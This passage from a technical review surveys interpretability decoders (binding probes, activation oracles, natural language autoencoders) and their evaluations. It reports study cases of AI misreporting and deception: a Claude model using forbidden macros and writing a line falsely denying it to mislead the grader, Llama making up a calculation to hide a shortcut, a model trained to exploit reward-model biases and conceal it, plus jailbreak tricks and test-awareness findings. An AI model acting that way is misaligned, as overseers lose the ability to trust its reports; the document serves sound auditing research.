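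Phrases can express more than single words can, and a candidate could in principle be a complete sentence. In one example, the model gave the same answer to a consistent problem and a contradictory one, but the readout for the contradictory one included *contradiction between the statements*. However, the model proposes candidates after reading the prompt, so a plausible phrase may come from the prompt, and only the score connects it with the activation. The main benchmark tests concepts such as *black hole*, not sentences with reversed roles.

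### Does the workspace bind concepts to roles?

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a readout of *spider*, *legs* and *eight* doesn't show how these concepts fit together. The model might organise them in a way the J-lens can't detect. *A Bag of Concepts?* tested this possibility on Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-27B-IT.

The test used three pairs of people (doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger) and four sentence constructions. Each family of four sentences varied who acted and who came first in the sentence, as in the earlier example of the doctor and the lawyer. The test included 600 families, or 2,400 sentences, for each model.

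The first experiment split the activation at the end of each sentence into a J-space part, made from 16 J-lens directions, and the remainder. Linear probes then predicted whether a given person was the one acting. As a control, another probe used 16 random directions. Chance accuracy was 50%.

| Probe reads | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
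| Remainder | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| 16 random directions | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| J-space part | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

The roles are easy to read from the activation, but almost all of that information lies outside the J-space. Probes that can multiply pairs of numbers did not help.

The probes scored high only when they had trained on the same pair of people. For a pair left out of training, every probe at the end of the sentence scored below 50%, including the one on the full activation. The study attributes this to the probing setup. At the person's own token, the full activation scored 59–64% on new pairs and the J-space part 51–52%. These probes therefore found only a weak signal for roles that carried over to new people, even outside the J-space. In Qwen3.6-27B, the random directions scored 71%, more than the full activation that contains them, so some of these differences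 must come from how well the probes learned.

The second experiment pushed activations along a direction fitted to change a person's role. In the doctor and lawyer example, the model's preference for *doctor* averages 8.56 when the doctor acts and −1.69 when the lawyer does, a gap of 10.25. A push that affects the binding should shrink this gap, whereas one that only makes the model more likely to say *doctor* raises both numbers without changing the gap.

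In both Gemma models, pushes changed the answers the intended way, but they changed the gap no more than pushing along a direction fitted for someone who wasn't in the sentence. This is only weak evidence against binding. A separate check on the editing method, which swapped one person's J-lens direction for another's, failed in all three models, so the edits may have been too weak. The fitted direction is also computed from the full activation, so the result isn't specifically about the J-space.

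The third experiment removed the ten most active J-lens directions. Removing them at the person's token in Gemma-3-27B-IT lowered the model's accuracy at naming who acted from 99% to 74%, while it still scored 92% on a control question about which person matched a professional description. Removing random directions caused almost no damage specific to binding. The result held for two other lenses, including the R-lens. Removing the directions at the end of the sentence had no effect.

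Qwen3.6-27B showed almost no damage. The study counts Gemma-3-12B as another negative result, but that is less clear. Gemma's accuracy at the person's token fell from 88% to 74%, and the loss specific to binding was 27% of the original margin, compared with 10% for random directions. The study discounts this result because the role question and the control question were not equally difficult.

The positive result in Gemma-3-27B-IT need not conflict with the poor probe scores. The J-space might supply the concept *doctor* to a process elsewhere that assigns roles. Removing it would then damage binding even though the J-space doesn't contain the roles. The study doesn't test this explanation, and its results can't show whether the difference between models comes from size or instruction training.

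It covers one kind of relation in English, mostly at a single layer per model. Still, the probe results are a reason for caution about monitoring a model through the J-lens. In an example from *A Bag of Concepts?*, a model plotting to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a user plotting to deceive the model, so someone who saw only the concepts could not tell which was happening.

### Joining a dictionary to a measure of binding

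Chalmers proposes combining sparse autoencoders, which find concepts, with binding probes, which find which concepts belong together. The propositional probes of Feng and colleagues already detect binding, but they rely on closed lists of concepts. A combined decoder would run the autoencoder at each token, then use the measure of binding to join the tokens. It could link Ingrid to Peru without anyone having listed either, provided the dictionary has entries for both.

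The two parts are hard to combine because the measure compares whole activations. It gives one score for each pair of tokens, but about 100 entries may be active at each token. If the entries at one token include *Peru*, *South America* and *place name*, the measure would link all of them to Ingrid equally. Someone would still have to decide which entries are parts of a proposition and which describe the text or the model's behaviour.

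The output would be a group such as *Ingrid, Peru*, which is more than a list of concepts but less than a proposition. The propositional probes assign the relation *lives in* because Peru is on their list of countries. An open dictionary has no such list to determine the relation, and the measure is symmetric, so it can't determine which concept has which role.

Chalmers also suggests that some entries might stand for attitudes, such as having a goal, and that a similar method could bind these to propositions. But the existing measure joins one word to another, while an attitude has to attach to a whole proposition, which may not be located at any single token.

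## Decoders that answer questions about activations

Learned dictionaries and lenses describe an activation in separate words or phrases, and someone then has to work out how these fit together. A language model can write whole sentences, so several research groups have used one as the decoder. They take activations from the model they are studying (the target model), insert them into a second language model, usually a copy of the first, and ask it a question about them. They can ask the same decoder about a person's job, a hidden instruction or the target model's plans without training a separate probe for each.

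### Inserting an activation into a prompt

The simplest version involves no training. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) inserts an activation from one text into a prompt meant to bring out some of the activation's content. For instance, it takes the activation at "States" in a text that mentions the United States and substitutes it for the activation at "x" in the prompt "The largest city in x". If the model continues with "New York City", the inserted activation probably supplied the country.

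The output can be any text. When the inserted activations came from the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales", the model described a country in the United Kingdom at the first two layers, a royal title at layer 4 and Diana herself at layer 6.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested the method on 12 kinds of fact in the language model GPT-J and compared it with a separate probe for each kind. Inserting activations was significantly more accurate for six kinds and less accurate for one. For countries' currencies, it was right 51% of the time, against 18% for the probe. But the comparison favored the new method, because half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples, which is very little for training a probe. The researchers also tried inserting each activation at every layer and counted the answer as correct if any attempt produced it.

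A correct answer doesn't show that the activation contained the answer. If an activation identifies only the United States, the model may still recall New York City from its weights. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the later layers can add information in this way.

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, use a similar method, in which LLaMA-2-70B-Chat has to summarise a "message" that consists of the activation. The model often keeps writing after it has described the activation, so they score each word of the output:

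relevance = P(word, with the activation) − P(word, without it)

Both probabilities are conditional on the earlier words of the output. Suppose the output is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". If only the first two words score highly, the activation probably identified the mountain, and the model added the part about tourists.

In both methods, the model has to interpret an input unlike anything in its training. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) deals with this mismatch by training the decoder for the task, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. Its training data pairs activations with questions and answers about them. In a typical example, an instruction makes the target model adopt a persona, such as a pirate, and the question is about the assistant's tone. Some examples include only the activations from the user's message, which comes after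 the instruction, so the decoder has to find the traces that the instruction left in later activations.

### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, gave such decoders much more varied training, and named them activation oracles. An oracle answers a question in four steps:

1. **Record.** The target model reads a text, and the researcher records its activations at one layer, for one token or for many.
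2. **Write the prompt.** The oracle's prompt contains the layer number, a placeholder token for each activation, and a question such as "Is this statement true?"
3. **Inject.** After the oracle's second layer, the researcher adds each recorded activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
4. **Answer.** The oracle continues the prompt in the ordinary way.

The third step uses the formula

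h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

where v is the recorded activation, h is the oracle's activation at the placeholder, and the bars stand for length. Suppose h is (3, 4), with length 5, and v is (80, −60), with length 100. Dividing v by its length gives (0.8, −0.6), and multiplying by 5 gives (4, −3), so h′ is (7, 1). The injected vector always has the same length as h, which keeps it within the range the oracle can handle. It also means that (8, −6) would have given the same result. The oracle receives the direction of an activation but not its size.

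Pan and colleagues replaced the placeholder's activation instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacement after the second layer, the activations at the placeholders grew about 100,000-fold during training.

The training data consist of a million examples of three kinds:

| Task | Examples | What the oracle has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about instructions | 64,000 | Describe the target model's instructions or persona, using the *LatentQA* data |
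| Yes-or-no questions | 336,000 | Judge, for example, whether a statement is true or a film review is negative |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Write the words just before or just after the recorded activations |

Context prediction needs no labels because the text supplies the answers. Training takes little compute by the standards of language models. The oracle for Qwen3-8B took about ten hours on a single GPU.

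### Content that the text does not mention

An oracle that has learned to predict nearby words might answer many questions by text inversion, that is, by reconstructing the input text and answering from it. Karvonen and colleagues therefore focused on information the text did not state.

One test used twenty versions of Gemma-2-9B that had each learned to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle received activations from a prompt that demanded the word, and had to answer "What is the secret word in this text?" It was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of activations. An oracle trained only on questions about instructions scored 4.4% with activations from the whole prompt, but 21.6% with a single activation from the start of the model's reply.

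In another test, Llama-3.3-70B received an extra instruction in base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. The model had learned to follow such instructions without revealing them. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best interpretability method. This is weaker evidence that the oracle can read content absent from the text, since the prompt contains the instruction in coded form. A third test was about the user's gender. On one of the three tests, the oracle did worse than having the model continue from words such as "The secret is", a simple method that doesn't use activations.

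An oracle can also describe the difference between two activations. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on bad advice, for example about money. They then gave each trained model and its original version a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The oracle described the differences between the two models' activations, and an AI agent used these descriptions to guess the subject of the training. On average the agent identified the general subject, as it did with an earlier method that needed tuning for each task.

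In the hardest test, the researchers trained target models on biographies of 100 fictional people, then gave the models only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle for the person's favourite food, sport and so on. The oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without oracle training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The low scores may be partly due to the target models, which answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, so their activations may not represent the facts very clearly.

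Oracles seem to benefit from both more varied training and more examples. Those trained on all three tasks did best in ten of twelve combinations of model and test. Since adding tasks also adds examples, Karvonen and colleagues compared two training sets of 400,000 examples each for Qwen3-8B. The set that included context prediction gave better results on most tests than the set without it, and the full million examples gave better results still.

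### Answers that pass through a list of concepts

An oracle's answer doesn't show what in the activations produced it. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, try to show this by passing the information through a short list of concepts. An encoder, much like the first half of a sparse autoencoder, scores each token's activation on 32,768 learned concepts and keeps the 16 with the highest scores. The decoder, a fine-tuned copy of the target model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, receives these concepts and a question, but never the activations. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it has to select concepts that are useful for many questions.

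Most of the training uses ordinary web text in passages of 48 tokens. Llama processes the first 32 tokens, the encoder compresses the activations of the last 16 of those, and the decoder predicts the 16 tokens that follow. The decoder then learns to answer questions about what Llama infers about its user, such as the user's job. On age and gender, which were left out of this training, it did about as well as a *LatentQA* decoder with access to the full activations.

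The decoders can reveal things that the target model misreports. In one experiment, the user asked Llama for a prime number, such as the 9,973rd, and included the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to make up a clever calculation. Given activations from the user's message, the decoders more often mentioned the secret hint.

Huang and colleagues also tested tricks that get Llama to produce dangerous instructions, and asked the decoder what the assistant was thinking about. When the trick was to present the instructions as part of a dream, the decoder mentioned the harmful act 50% of the time, while all other methods stayed below 30%. For a more complicated trick, however, the list of concepts lowered the success rate, which more than tripled when the list was removed at test time.

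Llama's refusals of harmful requests show how the list helps with checking. Llama usually cites the user's safety when it refuses. When asked whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that included "legal or formal contexts". That description also covers full stops and references to future events, so the match only weakly supports the decoder's answer. Huang and colleagues found stronger support when Llama mistakenly claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The decoder mentioned dates about 30% of the time, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier work had shown that suppressing neurons for dates corrects this mistake.

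The encoder and decoder train together, so they could in principle develop a code in which particular sets of concepts stand for whole propositions, and a person who read the concepts' descriptions one by one would miss it. Even a short list has room for such a code, since there are about 10^59 ways to choose 16 concepts out of 32,768, far more than Miller's estimate of the number of twenty-word English sentences.

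### Vague and false answers

Most of the evidence for oracles comes from models that researchers trained to hide something. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tried the released oracles on more ordinary behaviour, mainly the reasoning of Qwen3-32B. About half of one set of 77 answers were too vague to be useful. For example, when asked what the model was uncertain about, the oracle answered that it was the accuracy of its initial calculation, which would fit almost any calculation.

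Other answers were specific and wrong. While the model worked on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle described it as considering "the number of eggs laid by the first and second hens". This is a confabulation, a specific claim that neither the text nor the activation supports. In another test, where the oracle had to predict the result of a sum just before the model gave it, it repeatedly answered 10 and 12, even when the true result was 138 or −8369. Jakkli and colleagues note that the right number may still have ranked high among the oracle's possible answers, a possibility they didn't check thoroughly.

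The oracle did better when it could choose from four possible reasons why the model was about to change course. It picked the right one 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the same few words, though the test had just 15 questions. When the researchers added a faint "pirate" direction to the activations, too weak to change the model's text visibly, the oracle detected it and mentioned the sea. Jakkli and colleagues think this sensitivity may explain the good results on specially trained models, since such training can push all the activations in one direction, which is easy to detect.

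In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) partly blame the *LatentQA* questions, which often ask for details that may not be in the activations, so the oracle learns to guess. For their replacement data, a language model splits a piece of the target model's reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The oracle receives activations from the first part. The question should be hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from its activations.

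They also used the target model's own reasoning for context prediction, supplied activations from five neighbouring layers, and doubled the injection strength. To measure the effect, they built AObench, a set of eleven evaluations covering secret words, vagueness, false details and the model's next change of course, among other things. A score of 0 corresponds to chance.

| Training recipe | AObench score |
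|---|---|
| Original recipe | 0.244 |
| Original recipe with the model's own reasoning for context prediction | 0.274 |
| Original recipe with the new questions | 0.310 |
| All four changes | 0.435 |

The new questions made answers more specific, which at first led to more false claims because vague answers are less likely to be false. Stronger injection then raised the score for avoiding false claims from 79% to 85%. Bauer and colleagues consider the oracles much more pleasant to use but only slightly more capable.

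Bauer and colleagues also dispute one of the negative results. Jakkli and colleagues tested whether the oracle could tell when Qwen changed its answer to please the user. At best it scored 0.60 on the ranking measure described earlier for truth probes, where guessing scores 0.5. Bauer and colleagues argue that the oracle tends to answer "no" to every question, which hides what it can detect. On their own version of the task, the original oracle's answers were right only 50% of the time, but ranking the cases by its probability of "yes" gave a score of 0.83. This objection doesn't settle the matter, because the 0.60 was already a ranking score. The bias could explain it only if Jakkli and colleagues ranked the cases by the oracle's final answers rather than by its probabilities.

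After further training on narrow tasks, Bauer and colleagues' oracles regularly matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. Someone who knows the question in advance and has labelled examples may therefore do just as well with a linear probe, which is far smaller and can't generate a made-up story. An oracle can combine activations in ways that a linear probe can't, which should help it work out who has which job from an additive code, but the narrow tasks showed no such advantage.

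### Knowing when to believe an answer

An oracle gives an answer even when it has detected nothing in the activations. One remedy is to sample several answers to the same question and check whether they agree. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers and accepted one only if at least eight agreed. The accepted answers were right 94% of the time, compared with 47% for single answers. But only 19% of cases passed this filter, which implies that it also rejected about six in ten of the cases the oracle could have got right.

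Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared several ways of assigning confidence to an oracle's answer. They tested four oracles on the secret-word task with twenty possible words, using 6,000 combinations of word, prompt and question for each oracle. They either let the oracle write its answer freely or calculated the probability it gave each of the twenty words and took the most probable word.

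The last three columns use the same ranking measure to show how well three kinds of confidence separate right answers from wrong ones.

| Target model | Free answers correct | Best of 20 words correct | Agreement of 20 free answers | Probability among the 20 words | Number the oracle writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
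| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.53 |

The oracles' numerical confidence ratings were not a useful guide to whether their answers were correct. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote 100 almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave higher ratings on average when it was wrong. Torrielli and colleagues suggest that oracles inherit this behavior from chat models.

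A confidence score can rank answers well and still be consistently too high or too low. If it is calibrated, answers with a confidence of 80% are right 80% of the time. For free answers, agreement was also the best calibrated measure. With the usual amount of randomness, it differed from the true accuracy by 6 to 18 percentage points on average, depending on the oracle. Five secret words with known answers were enough to adjust the randomness and reduce this gap.

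Free answers are less accurate than choices from a list of candidates because generic words compete with the right one. Suppose the right word is "moon", one of twenty candidates. An oracle gives "moon" a probability of 0.10, "gold" 0.05, the other eighteen candidates 0.05 together, and "secret", which is not a candidate, 0.30. The oracle would answer "secret" if it wrote freely, but "moon" if it had to choose a candidate, because "moon" has 0.10/0.20, or 50%, of the candidates' total probability. Almost all the wrong free answers in the experiment named none of the candidates.

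The same contrast applies between asking an oracle about a particular word and asking it to list words. It may have good evidence for a word but fail to produce it unless someone suggests it. Torrielli and colleagues consider the case without candidates or known answers the hardest and the most important for auditing, since an auditor looking for a hidden goal doesn't know what it is. The question can also reveal part of the answer. For example, "What is the secret word in this text?" implies that there is a secret and that it is one word.

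### Roles, negation and unseen relations

Because a free-form answer is a whole sentence, it can look more like a decoded proposition than a list of concepts does, even when the oracle has decoded only one concept. Naming a secret word or a user's gender takes only one, and the oracle, as a language model, can build a fluent sentence around it. A test of whether a decoder recovers how concepts fit together has to keep the concepts the same and change only how they are combined.

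None of these studies reports a test that swaps two people's roles or adds a "not" to see whether the answer changes. Oracles are trained to judge whether complete statements, such as "The city of Paris is in Italy", are true. But as with truth directions, success on such statements may not carry over to negated ones. One AObench evaluation supplies activations for the same words from different contexts, but it doesn't vary who did what to whom.

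There is more evidence about unseen relations. The *Patchscopes* method involves no training, so every relation is new to it. Pan and colleagues tested their decoder on relations absent from its training data. Both tests concern general knowledge, such as a country's currency, so the decoder could have produced the answer from its own weights, as with New York City. These results show that a decoder can answer a new question, which a per-proposition probe can't do, but they don't show that it found the relation in the activations.

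The fictional biographies avoid part of this problem. Karvonen and colleagues shuffled the attributes among the 100 people, so a name gives no hint of a favourite food, and the oracle hadn't learned the biographies. But each prompt mentions only one person, so the food could only belong to that person. The coded instructions are closer to whole propositions, and recovering 59% of them is impressive, but this test also didn't include pairs of instructions with the same words in different roles.

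An experiment in *SelfIE* comes closest to testing pairing. It used the text adventures on which Li, Nye and Andreas had tested their bilinear probe. After a text that described several objects, Chen and colleagues took the activation at the last mention of one object and asked which of two states the object was in. The answers were correct 60–80% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 50% for guessing. This was about as accurate as a bilinear probe trained on 100 examples. However, the experiment tests pairing only when the wrong option was the state of another object in the same text.

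A stricter test could use "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." and the same text with the jobs swapped. An oracle could correctly describe both texts as being about people in medicine and science without decoding who has which job. Asking "What is Greg's job?" would test whether it had decoded the pairing, and a third text, "Greg is not a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", would test whether it can decode negation. Researchers could also give the oracle only one activation, from later in the text, so that it couldn't work out the pairing just from the order of the words.

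## Decoders that describe activations without being asked

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without being given a question, unlike an activation oracle, which answers only the questions someone thinks to ask. The autoencoder is a pair of language models: one turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The pair is trained to rebuild activations accurately, so nobody has to label them or decide beforehand what the texts should mention. Of the methods described so far, this method comes closest to listing the propositions a network represents.

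Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed the method at Anthropic and used it to check new Claude models before release (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Chalnev (2026) independently arrived at nearly the same design in *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles*, working with the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

### Turning an activation into text and back

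Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the first model the verbalizer and the second the reconstructor. Both start as copies of the target model, and they process an activation in four steps:

1. **Record.** The target model reads a text, and the researchers take its activation h at one token in a middle or late layer. They rescale it to length 1.
2. **Describe.** The verbalizer's prompt asks for an explanation of a vector and contains a placeholder token. The activation, multiplied by a constant, takes the placeholder's place, and the verbalizer writes a few short passages.
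3. **Rebuild.** The reconstructor reads the description and predicts an activation ĥ. It has only the target model's layers up to the one that produced h.
4. **Compare.** The error is |h − ĥ|², the squared distance between the two activations.

If h is (0.8, 0.6) and ĥ is (0.6, 0.8), for example, the error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. To put the average error on a meaningful scale, the researchers compare it with the error from always predicting the average activation:

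fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average error / error from predicting the average)

Suppose the average error is 0.08 and predicting the average activation would give 0.32. The fraction is then 1 − 0.08/0.32 = 0.75. A fraction of 0 means the descriptions don't help, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The reconstructor isn't given the original text, so a score well above 0 means the descriptions carry a lot of information about the activations. But the score counts all variation in the activations equally. If the activations for Alice giving Bob apples and Bob giving Alice apples differ only slightly, a description can confuse the two and barely lower the score.

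### Why the verbalizer needs reinforcement learning

The reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression. Its prediction changes smoothly with its weights, so the training procedure can calculate how to adjust each weight to reduce the error.

This doesn't work for the verbalizer, whose weights affect the error only through the words it writes. A small change to the weights makes "rabbit" slightly more or less likely, but the reconstructor still receives either "rabbit" or another word, so the calculation can't trace the error back through that choice. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those with lower reconstruction error more likely. If four descriptions give errors of 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, the first becomes more likely and the last less likely.

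This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true. In early experiments that began with plain copies of the target model, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore added a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a text cut off at a random point and summarizes what a language model would probably be representing there. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. After this stage alone, reconstruction explains 30–40% of the variance. During the reinforcement learning that follows, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from straying far from its earlier style.

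The resulting descriptions don't seem to rely on a hidden code. Shuffling their points, paraphrasing them or translating them into French reduced the reconstruction score only slightly. However, the verbalizer first learns to imitate the warm-start summaries, which Claude guesses from the text without access to the activations.

### Content that nobody asked about

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation it switched to Russian, and the descriptions of its activations repeatedly suggested that the user was really a native Russian speaker. These suggestions began before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

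Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the right language appeared in the descriptions well before the model used it, and other foreign languages hardly ever appeared. The researchers therefore suspected that the training data contained faulty examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language, and they later found such examples.

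The researchers argue that no one would have thought to ask an oracle whether the user was secretly Russian. They also consider an unprompted statement better evidence than an answer, because a question gives the decoder something to guess from. The discovery in the training data is good evidence that the descriptions were roughly right, but it doesn't confirm the whole proposition. Counting mentions of "Russian" tests for a concept, and a learned dictionary with an entry for Russian might have given the same warning.

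Another case depends more on how the concepts fit together. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros (shortcuts that run a stored set of commands). It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. According to the descriptions, this line was meant to mislead whoever graded the task, a purpose the model's own output never mentioned. A list containing *macro*, *grader* and *false* would not have given that purpose. But nobody could check the purpose independently, whereas the training data made such a check possible for the language switching.

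Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions of activations reveal anything that asking the model directly does not. Qwen3-8B had to judge a blogger's age group, the period when a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 wordings they tried, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of a few activations than when it read the text itself. The activations apparently contained information that Qwen couldn't report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so a more capable reader could have found the information without the activations.

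Descriptions can also show what training has changed. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied the method to the differences between an ordinary model's activations and those of versions that were each trained to hide a secret word. The descriptions revealed the word for most of these versions.

### An audit with the answer hidden

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to have a hidden objective. The audit came close to a blind test, in which whoever runs the decoder doesn't know what there is to find. The earlier researchers had first trained the model on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which described 52 biases in reward models, the automatic graders used in AI training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. For instance,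 it put chocolate in recipes because, according to the study, reward models gave such recipes higher scores.

The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could talk to the target and examine its activations. It won only if it discovered that the target knew about the biases and was exploiting them. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, auditors with a natural language autoencoder won 12–15% of the time without access to the target's training data. Auditors without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

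At a success rate of 12–15%, most audits still failed. The result also depended on the layer. An autoencoder trained just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, but one trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular biases. The autoencoder's own training data did not include the fictional study, but its verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained some information about the study. When a description named the study, the name may have come from those weights instead of the activation.

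The method also misses things. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned such a suspicion. Anthropic reports that, by this measure, the model suspected a test on 26% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. But in a test where the model could blackmail someone, the suspicion appeared more often in its written reasoning than in the descriptions. One reason is that 50 tokens cover only a small part of a long response, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion left it out. A proposition's absence from the descriptions is therefore only weak evidence that the network doesn't represent it.

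### Changing a description to change the output

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it usually completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed *rabbit* to *mouse*, *habit* to *house* and *carrot* to *cheese*. They then ran both versions of the description through the reconstructor and took the difference:

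Δ = rebuilt activation (mouse version) − rebuilt activation (rabbit version)

Adding a scaled version of this difference to the model's real activation at the line break changed the rhyme about half the time. The new lines usually ended in "mouse" or "house", but some were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the change may just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the model almost always gave an even number even though the user asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, so that it described even numbers as penalised. The resulting change to the activation produced more odd answers than a random change did. This is closer to editing a proposition, because the subject stays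 the same and only the claim about it changes. However, the original behaviour varied with small changes to the prompt and didn't seem to occur when the researchers used the model's public interface.

Both edits suggest that part of a description matches something the model uses, but they don't show that the rest is accurate. The description of the rabbit couplet also quoted a line about wearing a white jacket and painting in the summer, which was not in the prompt.

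### True themes and false details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the descriptions written for Opus 4.6 against the original texts. A claim's accuracy depended heavily on how specific it was.

| Kind of claim | Example | Claims that held up |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text is about records of Korea's Joseon dynasty. | 64% |
| Entity | The text mentions a Korean historical figure named Jungjong. | 28% |
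| Detail | The text contains a particular quotation. | 24% |

Most false claims were still related to the text. For example, one description named a specific Korean chronicle when the text was about Korean historical records in general.

This pattern is a serious problem for decoding propositions, because propositions depend on details such as who did what to whom. If someone treated the detailed claims as decoded propositions, only about a quarter of them would be true.

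In an example from Chalnev, a word problem has Alice giving apples to Bob, but the description at the token "She" had a girl called Sarah giving away marbles. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of error. The text stated that Jonn Hart is a stage name and gave the singer's real name. The description correctly indicated that a real name was coming, then offered three different wrong ones. In both cases, the description kept the outline and the roles in it but filled those roles with the wrong concepts. One would expect the opposite error from the J-lens, which can name the concepts without showing their roles. However, a verbalizer could also get the outline right by guessing from the kind of text.

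At least some of the missing details are in the activations. When Qwen3-8B was about to answer a simple multiplication with a two-digit result, Chalnev's descriptions never gave the exact answer, and they included its first digit only 52% of the time. A linear probe on the same activations identified the first digit correctly every time. Probes also beat the descriptions on all six yes-or-no tasks Chalnev tried, including judging whether a sentence was positive and whether it was in the past tense.

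Lek and colleagues tested the autoencoders that Anthropic had released for four open models. For Qwen2.5-7B, 93% of the autoencoder's claims about the text were unsupported or contradicted by it. The figure was 83% for Gemma-3-12B and 76% for both Gemma-3-27B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. When they trained their own autoencoders for three models, false claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate in the Claude models.

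The descriptions nevertheless distinguish between similar texts to some extent. Lek and colleagues paired texts that shared many words but gave different answers to some question, and had a language model answer from a description alone. They illustrate this with "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and the question of who lent the book. Late in training, the right description raised the probability of the correct answer by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6 on average, compared with having no description, while the other text's description lowered it by a factor of about 2.5 to 6. The descriptions therefore contain more than the topic, but the questions covered many kinds of difference, including tone and grammar, and Lek and colleagues don't report a separate score for reversed roles.

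### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

If good reconstruction required true descriptions, training would eventually remove the false ones. A 2026 robustness study, which Lek and colleagues discuss, tested this by changing the warm start for Qwen2.5-7B.

In the first experiment, every warm-start summary ended with a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage. The verbalizer learned to add the sentence to everything it wrote, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within the first 12% of training. When the summaries instead expressed a fondness for Carthage throughout, that fondness took a little longer to disappear from the verbalizer's output. Descriptions have a length limit, so words that don't help the reconstructor take up space that useful words could fill.

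False statements about the text were much harder to remove. The researchers had Claude write summaries that were related to each text but untrue, then trained a second autoencoder on them. Another copy of Claude judged how many of the claims in each autoencoder's descriptions were true of the text.

| Warm start | Variance explained after training | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after |
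|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders rebuilt activations almost equally well, although more than 99% of the second one's claims were implausible. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary autoencoder's claims less truthful.

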